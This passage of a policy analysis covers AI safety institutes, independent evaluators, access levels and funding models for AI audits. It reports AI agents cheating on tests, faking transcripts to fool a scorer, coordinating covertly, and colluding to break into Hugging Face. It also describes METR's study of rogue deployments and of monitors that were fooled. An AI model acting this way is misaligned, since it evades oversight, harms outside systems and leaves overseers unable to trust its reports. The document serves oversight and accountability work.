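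Some of the center's research is closely related to loss of control. Its website features a post called *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, and a model that cheats on a test is presumably doing something its developers didn't want. The center's July report on GLM-5.2 also measured how well the model resisted agent hijacking, in which an outsider takes over an AI agent by feeding it hidden instructions. NIST reported that the model appeared potentially more robust than other Chinese open-weight models. Hijacking is closer to ordinary security, though, because it involves an attacker.

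But the center has published nothing like the British institute's studies of Mythos 5 and the two Astra models. Both institutes have security mandates, so the mandates can't explain the difference. The British institute's larger budget, broader mission and greater freedom to publish are more likely reasons.

On the day of the British announcement, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), which argued that the name was not worth fighting over as long as an institute covered both misuse and technical faults in the AI systems themselves. It compared covering only misuse to worrying about an airplane's pilot while ignoring whether the plane is safe. It also warned that the British institute might make this mistake, since the harms on its new list all had a clear perpetrator. That concern now looks misplaced, but whether an institute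 covers both kinds of risk is a good test. The British institute does well on it, while the US center covers misuse and, as far as outsiders can tell, does little on loss of control.

### The argument for engaging

The main benefit of working with the institutes is their access to models. The US center can test models before release and, according to Executive Gov, again after deployment. A nonprofit that improves one of the center's tests may therefore affect what happens to a model it would never be allowed to see. The center doesn't need to publish the results for this to happen, but the developer or someone in government must act on them.

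The institutes also have political support that safety groups lack. Members of Congress from both parties objected to the publication halt, and Budd praised the center as a trusted resource for American AI companies. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to ABC News. Support from both parties and the industry gives the center a better chance of surviving the next election, and if it survives, so would any tests outsiders have built into it.

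But that support is narrower than it looks. The public work Budd and Khanna singled out was about Chinese models, and neither complaint shows that Congress would defend a test for loss of control. A company may also support a tester partly because the tester can't block its releases.

Another argument is that misuse and loss of control overlap. An AI agent trying to escape its developer's control would need to find software flaws, obtain passwords and avoid detection, and a human attacker would want a model to do the same things. A good cyber test therefore measures part of both risks. Research on whether models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested is also relevant to both, because such behavior can make any test misleading.

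The overlap has limits, since DualChem could not detect a model that resists being shut down. A hacking test shows what a model can do when told to attack, not whether it would attack without being told. The British institute learned about such behavior only because a model went beyond its instructions and staff followed up. An outside partner could make this less dependent on luck by asking institutes to record unsanctioned actions in every cyber test, whether or not they help the model complete the task. This would cost little, and officials could justify it on security grounds alone.

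### The argument against

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, objected to the British renaming because the institute was going to work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm. AI companies were selling their models for military use at the time. Khlaaf welcomed the possibility that the institute would examine the risks of this, but worried that superficial testing, presented as security work, would clear the models before they were ready. AI models can have security holes, and attackers may be able to extract sensitive training data. Khlaaf wanted independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry.

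The institute's later work answers part of this concern, since its reports on Mythos 5 and the Astra models identified problems. But those reports covered general-purpose models, and they don't show how carefully anyone checks a model for military use, where the results are more likely to be secret. The point about industry also still applies, because Anthropic and OpenAI help pay for the Alignment Project and the institute depends on them for access. Staff may treat the companies favorably without being asked, simply because they know that access could end.

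Secrecy is a more practical problem, because if an institute can't publish, its partner may know of a danger and be unable to warn anyone. That could be worse than not knowing, since the partner may also feel obliged to stay silent about related things it learned elsewhere. Staff with security clearances have to be careful about this for years after they leave.

The third worry is that well-known safety organizations lend credibility to a narrow program. Suppose the center tests a model for cyber and biological risks, finds nothing alarming, and names a respected nonprofit as a partner. Many people would conclude that the model was safe in general. The nonprofit would have helped create that impression even if it had asked for loss-of-control tests and officials had refused. This worry matters less for an organization that contributes only something like a file format, which would reassure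 few people.

The center's informal line to the White House makes all of this more uncertain, since it could bring both the hoped-for money and standing and the feared political interference. Caroline Siegel Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who could make policy in the public's interest. A center close to the president might more easily get officials to act on a cyber finding that suited them, but find it harder to report one that embarrassed a favored company. The administration hasn't said how it will check whether companies keep to their voluntary safety pact, so it's also unclear whether it wants to hear unfavorable findings.

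### When to walk away

Publication rights should probably come first in any negotiation. In the invented example from the previous section, the security-focused institute had a 0.021 chance of finding a dangerous tendency to evade control and getting someone to act on it. A partner who improved its tests, raising the chance of detection from 0.7 to 0.9, would increase this to 0.027. A partner who could publish the findings, raising the chance that they reach someone able to act from 0.3 to 0.9, would increase it to 0.063.

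An organization should therefore settle its limits before it signs anything, when refusing is still easy. It should leave, or not join, if:

- the institute demands a permanent veto over findings that the partner made with its own staff and no secret information (a delay while a developer fixes a flaw is reasonable, and so is removing dangerous details);
- officials change a joint finding and won't let the partner say that it disagrees;
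- the institute or a developer cites the partnership as evidence that a model is safe, when nobody tested for loss of control, and refuses to correct this;
- the agreement restricts what the partner can say about AI policy or about other companies' models;
- after a year or so, the partner can't point to any test or decision that changed because it was there.

The last condition is hard to apply to classified work, where the partner may have to accept a private assurance. It could do so once, but after a second year of only assurances, it should assume the work isn't reaching anyone.

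On present evidence, the British institute is well within these limits, but it is less clear whether the US center is. Outsiders can reply to the center's requests for comments, give it tests and sign agreements like Scale's while remaining free to publish their own work, and they would lose little if the center changed again. Sending some of a small organization's best researchers to help test American models in secret is much riskier, at least until the center has a permanent director and can publish again. It would make most sense for people with rare skills in biology or cybersecurity, which the center is asking for, and least for specialists in loss of control, whose work the center may never use.

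A nonprofit also has to be able to afford to leave. If it gets half its budget from an institute, it will find reasons to stay, so it should cap the institute's share of its budget before it takes the first grant.

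## What independent evaluators can test and how much access they get

A nonprofit or funder that would rather not work on an institute's terms can support an independent evaluator. These organizations are outside both government and the AI developers, and they test models or examine how developers handle risk. The field is small. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defense think tank RUSI, gives four examples: METR; Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue goals nobody gave them; Irregular, which tests models' hacking skills; and AVERI, which works on auditing.

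Independent evaluators can run most of the kinds of tests that government institutes run. They can test what a model can do, what it tends to do, whether its safeguards withstand determined attempts to bypass them, and how much it helps a person do something harmful. Tests of a model's tendencies matter most for loss of control. Developers already use outsiders for such tests. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of the model and had them assess scheming, deception, the ability to undermine oversight, hacking and laboratory planning. Outside evaluators therefore have the skills, and what they can find out depends mostly on how much access a developer gives them.

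### How an outside assessment runs

Before an assessment, the evaluator and the developer agree on which models or events it will cover, what the evaluator may see and what it may publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that these agreements are typically one-off, confidential contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Evaluators also have their own secrecy rules. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sorts information into six levels of sensitivity. At METR, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

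The developer decides which versions of the model, documents and staff evaluators can access, and for how long. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the British institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Evaluators usually choose their own testing methods, but they may need the developer to switch off the model's safeguards. They may also need a higher query limit, since a low one can leave too few results for reliable statistics.

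Next, the developer reviews a draft. It can correct mistakes and usually have confidential details removed. Sato, who works at METR, listed what METR took out of its public evaluation of GPT-5: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of this affected the conclusions. The evaluator then publishes, and the developer can publish its own account.

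A developer can limit the result at each of these steps. The agreement and the access probably matter most, because nobody can tell what an evaluator would have found in a model it never received. Redactions probably matter less, because readers can often tell that a report has them and the evaluator can state whether they changed its conclusions.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The broadest outside assessment so far is METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), an update for its donors, the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they use those models in-house.

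Government pre-deployment evaluations mostly miss how companies use their own models internally. A company can use a model for its own coding and research long before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, and a model trying to escape its developer's control would have good opportunities there. METR therefore asked whether AI agents inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

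Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's own summary, describes the approach as a study of means, motive and opportunity. To assess means, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's infrastructure. Agents could finish software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, at least where progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgment and predicting what an opponent would do.

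To assess motive, METR collected incidents from public reports, its own tests and private disclosures by the companies. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. On opportunity, it found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behavior but varied in quality. A METR researcher standing in for an AI agent at Anthropic disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR concluded that current models would find this very hard, because monitors that read their reasoning would catch them planning it.

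METR drew three conclusions:

- Agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.
- They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down.
- More robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

The middle conclusion is reassuring only if the company investigates, and the company would first need some reason to suspect a problem. The assessment describes the models of February and March 2026, and METR's forecast implies that it will soon be out of date.

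METR also had to rely on the companies' statements for some facts, such as that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible. It could count non-public incidents only if a company had noticed and disclosed them. METR gave each company a private report, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence METR used in public. Only four companies took part, and neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was among them.

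Still, METR reached a conclusion about the size of the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. It also showed that an evaluator can assess a whole company at regular intervals, which suits loss-of-control risks better than testing once per product launch.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited METR to investigate. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They reported the results in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

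In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw. This is impossible for an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs, which the designers hadn't intended. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they discovered they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

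The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Within hours they had found a way to produce the secret code that counted as proof of success, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents put a lot of effort into faking their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained commands that had not run, all apparently small trials of this faking.

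Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". This is publicly available, direct evidence about loss of control from a real event.

The investigators' access grew as they worked. OpenAI planned a single two-day visit but invited the team back twice, first to answer the team's questions about how it had assembled the data and then to fill gaps the team had pointed out in a draft. The number of transcripts rose from about 285 to about 1,300, all with the agents' raw reasoning. The team also talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. An evaluator who can tell the public that its data are incomplete evidently has some bargaining power, even without a legal right to more data.

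But OpenAI decided which dates were in scope. OpenAI and the team agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI added about whether the test's design had contributed to the behavior. The agreement excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. It also excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. Anyone trying to prevent the next incident would want to know most of these things. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) was still asking OpenAI when it had learned that its agents might have used other websites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed this.

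The team also could not question the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. There was far too much text for three people to read, so AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis. That model had itself taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught it making errors and describing the attackers too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

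OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed METR to publish 30 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private report, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR said that, except where the text noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

A footnote by Wijk and colleagues is more worrying than the redactions. They wrote that METR relies on good relationships with companies, and that they knew they might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They admitted that these concerns affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by their substantive conclusions. Most evaluators in this position must feel the same pressure, and few would disclose it in print.

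Representative Casar's office complained that giving "hand-picked" investigators six days of supervised access was no substitute for releasing the evidence. That is fair, although the investigators published much that embarrassed OpenAI. Casar's letter also cited their warning about errors in the AI-assisted analysis. Members of Congress could question OpenAI in this much detail partly because the report was public, and they could not do the same with a test result that the US center kept secret.

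### Four levels of assurance

Both METR projects involved unusual access, but readers can't judge from that alone how far to trust the results. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading developers. At higher levels, auditors take less on trust.

| Level | Length | What auditors get | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
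| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, a few interviews | Deliberate concealment, gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of decisions, interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
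| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them. They might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. That finding is useful, but it covers only one system and goes out of date quickly.

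AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the company's tests, check that the model they examined is the one in use, and compare written policies with what staff do. They could catch a company that was careless or had selected its most flattering results, but they still assume it isn't actively deceiving them.

At AAL-3, auditors follow major training runs and releases as they happen. This should expose most corner-cutting, provided the monitoring equipment works as intended and at least one auditor is honest and competent. AAL-4 relies on those assumptions as little as possible. It borrows from the verification of arms control treaties, where each side expects the other to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think it might one day be needed to check an agreement between the US and China.

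In January 2026, "Frontier AI Auditing" described only the first of its four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1) as achievable at the time. It projected that AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of the year and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 with enough investment. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

The paper counts METR's earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of the paper's many coauthors work at METR, but AAL-1 is the lowest level, so the rating does little to promote METR. The paper does not rate METR's Frontier Risk Report, which came out later. By the paper's criteria, that report seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR looked at whole companies and had one researcher working inside Anthropic for weeks, both of which are closer to AAL-2, but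 it still relied on the companies' word about how they had trained their models.

The Hugging Face investigation is harder to place on the scale, which is meant for planned audits. Six days is short even for AAL-1, but the raw transcripts were better evidence than an AAL-1 auditor would normally get. The team used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI in those six days, as much as the estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit. This suggests that the cost estimates, which Brundage and colleagues call very uncertain, may be too low for incidents of this size.

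### Deeper access and its dangers

Charnock and colleagues focus on what an evaluator needs to test a model for dangerous capabilities. They treat access as a combination of access to the model, information about it, and time, and they define three access levels (AL1 to AL3). These levels describe what a developer provides, unlike the assurance levels above, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves.

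At AL1, evaluators have black-box access, meaning they can send the model questions and read its answers, but they get little background information. This might be enough for a minor update. AL2 adds partial access to the model's internals and substantial background information, and suits a model with a significant jump in capabilities. At AL3, evaluators can see everything inside the model and retrain it. Charnock and colleagues would reserve this level for the biggest advances or for cases where the decision to release depends on the test.

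Deeper access mainly reduces false negatives, where a dangerous ability exists and the test misses it. For example, an evaluator who can retrain a model can find out whether it lacks an ability or has it but doesn't show it. More time also helps, because testers can design a test for the particular model and fix the test when it breaks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word, and the three levels are an attempt to define it.

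Developers have good reasons to hesitate before giving evaluators access. Someone who sees the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can work out parts of its design. A tester who has a version without safeguards could use it for a cyberattack. An evaluator that works for several companies may accidentally pass one company's secrets to another. Hurel and colleagues, who consulted 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators and elsewhere, list seven security risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, discovery of ways around its safeguards, accidental leaks, stolen login details, and access that continues after the work ends.

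The two groups recommend similar remedies. Testers should get only the access a particular test needs, through accounts that expire automatically and systems that log their activity. The most sensitive material can stay in a reading room at the developer's office. Hurel and colleagues match each kind of access to its risks and assign each precaution to the developer, the evaluator or both. They also want the field to agree on common terms and security standards and revise them as threats change. Their RUSI report treats security as a way to make more outside testing possible, though Google's support for the project might suggest a more cautious position.

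Vetting staff and buying secure equipment would be expensive for a small nonprofit. It is sensible for a developer to require both, but the requirement favors the few evaluators the developer already knows. A funder who wants more evaluators may therefore have to pay for security before paying for any tests.

The industry sees a narrower role for outside evaluators. According to Hurel and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry group, treats outside assessments as a complement to a developer's internal work, with three functions: confirming that the developer's own tests are sound, checking its claims by independent methods, and supplying skills or capacity it lacks. None of these functions gives evaluators a say over a model's release, and none clearly covers investigating the company itself, which Brundage and colleagues consider essential.

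### When access depends on goodwill

Every assessment described so far took place because a company agreed to it. METR said in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that how much evaluation it did itself would depend partly on companies' willingness to give access. Hurel and colleagues cite research that found some major developers gave outsiders almost no access to unreleased models.

Companies have reason to give independent evaluators access, because an outside assessment can reassure customers and governments, especially after a public disaster. On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly committed the company to giving independent evaluators the kind of ongoing access an employee has. Less than three weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked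 on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack. The company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It has not published the details.

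The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni maintain that they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and that OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation while it was going on. Balesni had been discussing limits on hard-to-monitor models with people at other companies and, according to the letter, removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang's case concerned an executive's email, which she could access for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove her access, and when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's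 Astra model to the press.

Outsiders can't tell which account of the dismissals is right. OpenAI may have good evidence that it can't share, and the researchers have an interest in their own version. Either way, the episode shows how much an evaluator depends on particular people. METR needed OpenAI staff to explain how the data had been assembled and to fetch more. Employees who saw a colleague lose a job and don't know exactly why will probably answer such questions more cautiously. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or reducing auditors' access. OpenAI told NPR that it had not abandoned its safety commitment (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

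Voluntary access also distorts the overall picture of the industry. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all developers are careless, and that 80% of the careful ones agree to an assessment but only 40% of the careless ones do. Only a third of the developers assessed would then be careless, compared with three-quarters of those that refused, so the published reports would make the industry look better than it is.

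For the same reason, a company's refusal to give access is informative. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw negative conclusions when a company withholds access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do. Evaluators could start publishing now which companies they asked, what they asked for and what they got. This would cost little money, but they might lose some goodwill.

### What only a government can do

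Even with better access, evaluators could not entirely replace the state. They still could not run tests that rely on classified knowledge, like the nuclear agency's work with Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues also expect AAL-4 audits to need government involvement for access to national security information, and for legitimacy and enforcement.

They propose that private auditors do most of the work while public authorities set minimum standards, decide who qualifies, and punish auditors who are negligent or misleading. Without public oversight, a company could choose the most lenient auditor. They do not recommend that governments do most of the auditing themselves, because officials have trouble hiring and keeping enough experts, and a single government auditor would concentrate a lot of power. How to appoint and pay private auditors is a separate problem.

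Independent evaluators also can't compel companies to cooperate. After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for companies to log such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the worst, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It could only recommend these steps. A coalition of AI policy and safety groups went further and asked the Trump administration to open its own investigation with help from independent auditors (MacKenzie, *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*). A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane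 crashes, and suggested making this compulsory after serious incidents if companies wouldn't offer it.

An investigator with those powers could have chosen its own dates and questions, traced the agents' activity inside OpenAI's infrastructure, and published without the company's approval. METR could only request more data, which OpenAI could refuse.

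## Who pays independent evaluators and who appoints them

Listed companies choose and pay the accountants who audit their books. An AI developer that hires an outside evaluator does the same, except that no federal regulator licenses the evaluator or inspects its work.

An evaluator with such a client has a reason to be lenient, because the client decides whether to renew the contract after reading the report. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud. The paper also cites research on financial auditing which found that such incentives generally tilt results towards management. People raised the same concern about AI with the US Commerce Department, and its telecommunications agency, the NTIA,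 recorded it in *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* (2024).

Besides the fee, evaluators may face pressure because they own shares in the developer or hope to work there one day. Some of the best evaluators come from AI companies, and they often hold shares that they can't sell for some time.

Even if nobody gives in to this pressure, letting the developer choose the evaluator is a problem. Suppose five honest evaluators would find a particular danger with probabilities of 0.3, 0.45, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9. A developer that wanted a clean report would pick the first. If someone else assigned one of the five at random, the chance of finding the danger would be 0.6, twice as high. So changing who pays solves only part of the problem if the developer still chooses.

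### Donations

METR has gone furthest in avoiding funding from AI companies. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, this TED funding initiative raised about $38 million in 2024 for Canary, a project by METR and the research institute RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of this was for METR. METR's other supporters include foundations, individual donors and UK AISI. It states that it has accepted no funding from AI companies.

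METR's $17 million grant was large for a small nonprofit, but it would not go far given what audits cost. A basic audit, at the lowest of the four AI Assurance Levels, costs an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, so the grant would pay for about 28 to 57 of them if METR did nothing else. Continuous audits of six developers, at $3 million a year each, would use up the grant within a year.

METR accepts free tokens, the units of text developers bill for when someone uses their models. It uses them for research, engineering and evaluations, so a developer could do real damage by withdrawing them. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, listed this free access among the organization's conflicting incentives. The dependence would matter less if developers had to give every qualified evaluator free access. The EU's code of practice is a step toward such a requirement for models that could pose systemic risks,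 according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

METR has also become stricter about gifts from people who work at AI companies. In the same fundraising post, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. That limit was loose, because an evaluator that got 45% of its budget from the staff of companies it assessed would have struggled to persuade people that it was independent.

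METR currently cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees" (*Why donate?*). The words "at the direction of" stop an employee from sending the money through a friend or a fund. The ban probably costs METR a lot, since these employees understand its work unusually well and many are rich. They may soon be much richer. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, noted that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. But this wealth makes the ban more necessary, because a donor with most of their savings in Anthropic shares would lose money if METR found something alarming about Anthropic.

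The ban as worded on the donation page doesn't mention former employees or outside investors, who may hold as many shares as current employees. METR relies partly on disclosure for such cases. Its policy is to report in each assessment any relevant conflict of interest it couldn't remove.

Donors can also bias an evaluator in the opposite direction. People who give to METR mostly worry about AI, and they might give to something else after a long series of reassuring reports. METR's work shows little sign of this bias so far, and its Frontier Risk Report was partly reassuring. Still, an evaluator that depends on donors should probably want some who would be glad to hear that the risk is low.

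Donations fund AVERI, which was founded by a former OpenAI policy chief. AVERI works on standards for audits and doesn't carry out audits itself. By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million. Standards are well suited to donor funding because a good standard helps everyone, so no single company has much reason to pay for it, whereas a developer that buys an audit gets a report it can show to customers. Because AVERI doesn't have to win audit contracts, it can recommend strict rules without losing a client.

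Neither organization's funding solves the problem of who appoints evaluators, since each company still decides whether to give METR access. Koivula and Tlaie also consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support a whole field of assessors.

### Government contracts

A government can pay evaluators without wanting a flattering report about a company. In 2024 the NTIA favored more federal support for independent auditing and for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Little of that support is visible in the US center's budget of $10 million a year. The center could buy between 17 and 33 basic audits a year if it spent the full amount on them.

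METR, an American nonprofit, has a small paid contract with the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees advanced models. It advises the office on methods for assessing loss-of-control risks, a subject missing from the American center's task list.

Under government contracts, officials choose the subject, as they did with Scale AI's chemistry benchmark. An evaluator that depended on American contracts in 2025 would have had to follow the shift to security or find other funding. Governments may also have their own reasons to want a developer to succeed, such as Britain's growth agreement with Anthropic. A contract that lets the evaluator publish without the agency's approval would address some of these problems, and having several governments as clients would also help.

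### A pooled industry fund

Developers have far more money than donors, and that money can fund assessments without each developer paying its own assessor. Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund. The leading companies would each pay in a fixed share of what they invest in general-purpose AI, for example 0.05% of capital spending. A company that spent $19 billion would owe $9.5 million, and one that spent $100 billion would owe $50 million, which is roughly what large American companies pay their financial auditors. Philanthropists could also contribute.

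The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. An independent nonprofit would then run the fund. It would decide which assessors qualify, based on their red-teaming record and security, and would select and pay them. Assessors would have to move to a different company after a set period. They could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Formal accreditation would come later, once the field had agreed on standards.

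Paying an evaluator from a fund shared by several developers removes most of the pressure that fees create to soften reports. Suppose an evaluator earns $1 million a year from a single developer and expects four more years of work. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing that work by 40 percentage points, the expected cost to the evaluator is $1.6 million. If six developers instead contribute equally to a fund that pays the same amount, the evaluator loses only a sixth of its income when the offended developer quits, so the expected cost falls to about $270,000.

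But all six developers might prefer mild assessments. They could agree to shrink the fund or lobby for lenient criteria, and no law would stop them. The fund also wouldn't guarantee access. Koivula and Tlaie suggest encrypted analysis and secure test environments, which would reassure a company worried about theft but wouldn't persuade one with something to hide. Members would need to promise access when they joined and lose their membership if they broke it.

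Germany's TÜV system of safety inspection is an encouraging historical model for the fund. It grew out of an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect boilers after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865. But a factory owner whose boiler exploded lost the boiler and perhaps the factory, while most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company, so a developer has less reason to pay for strict inspections. Koivula and Tlaie recognize this and want liability laws that would make developers bear more of the cost of such harm, along with lower insurance premiums for companies that submit to credible assessments.

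### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new federal clearinghouse that would assign an auditing firm to each audit. Developers that opted in would pay fees to the clearinghouse, which would also accredit firms against minimum standards and help new ones enter the market. The government would directly oversee the auditors.

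The memo draws on American practice in other industries. For example, an independent board, overseen by the government, supervises the firms that audit public companies. The clearinghouse would go further, because public companies still choose their own auditors.

One reason not to have a federal agency test the models itself is that, according to the Federation of American Scientists, recent Supreme Court decisions have made agencies less independent and reduced the weight of their expertise. *Loper Bright* ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. The think tank expects more partisan influence as a result, and wants Congress to ensure that agencies can still oversee private auditors. Congress should probably also write the clearinghouse's powers, funding and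 method of assigning auditors into law, so that a cabinet secretary can't rewrite them, as happened at the US center.

For companies that join, this plan deals with both the fee and the choice of auditor. In the earlier example of five evaluators, the average chance of finding the danger would rise from 0.3 to 0.6, and an evaluator that wrote a harsh report could still expect its next assignment. But joining is optional, so a developer can stay out if it expects a bad result or leave after getting one. Congress could discourage this, for instance by requiring any company that sells AI to the government to take part.

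The clearinghouse could also become a political tool. If a president can dismiss the person who assigns auditors, that person may send friendly auditors to companies the president favors and hostile ones to the rest. This is a realistic worry given the present administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Drawing auditors by lot from a public list would make this much harder, but the list would have to be long enough, and very few organizations can currently do the work.

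| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | The developer | The developer | A lenient evaluator gets more work |
| Donations | Foundations and individuals | The evaluator offers, the developer accepts or refuses | Too little money, no right of access |
| Government contract | Taxpayers | An agency | Officials choose the subject |
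| AI Assessment Fund | Developers jointly | An independent nonprofit | Developers can shrink the fund together |
| Federal clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse | Developers can stay out, and politicians can interfere |

### The White House Accord

What the United States has adopted so far is closest to the first row. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the US center, is not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarizes the four commitments. Each company should:

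- run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways;
- have an internal team check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work;
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and make sure that problems get fixed.

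The first commitment explicitly includes alignment, which is better than one might expect from an administration that left loss of control off the center's task list. A model that breaks into a system without being told to is a fair example of loss of control, and three of the signatories had recently disclosed incidents of roughly this kind.

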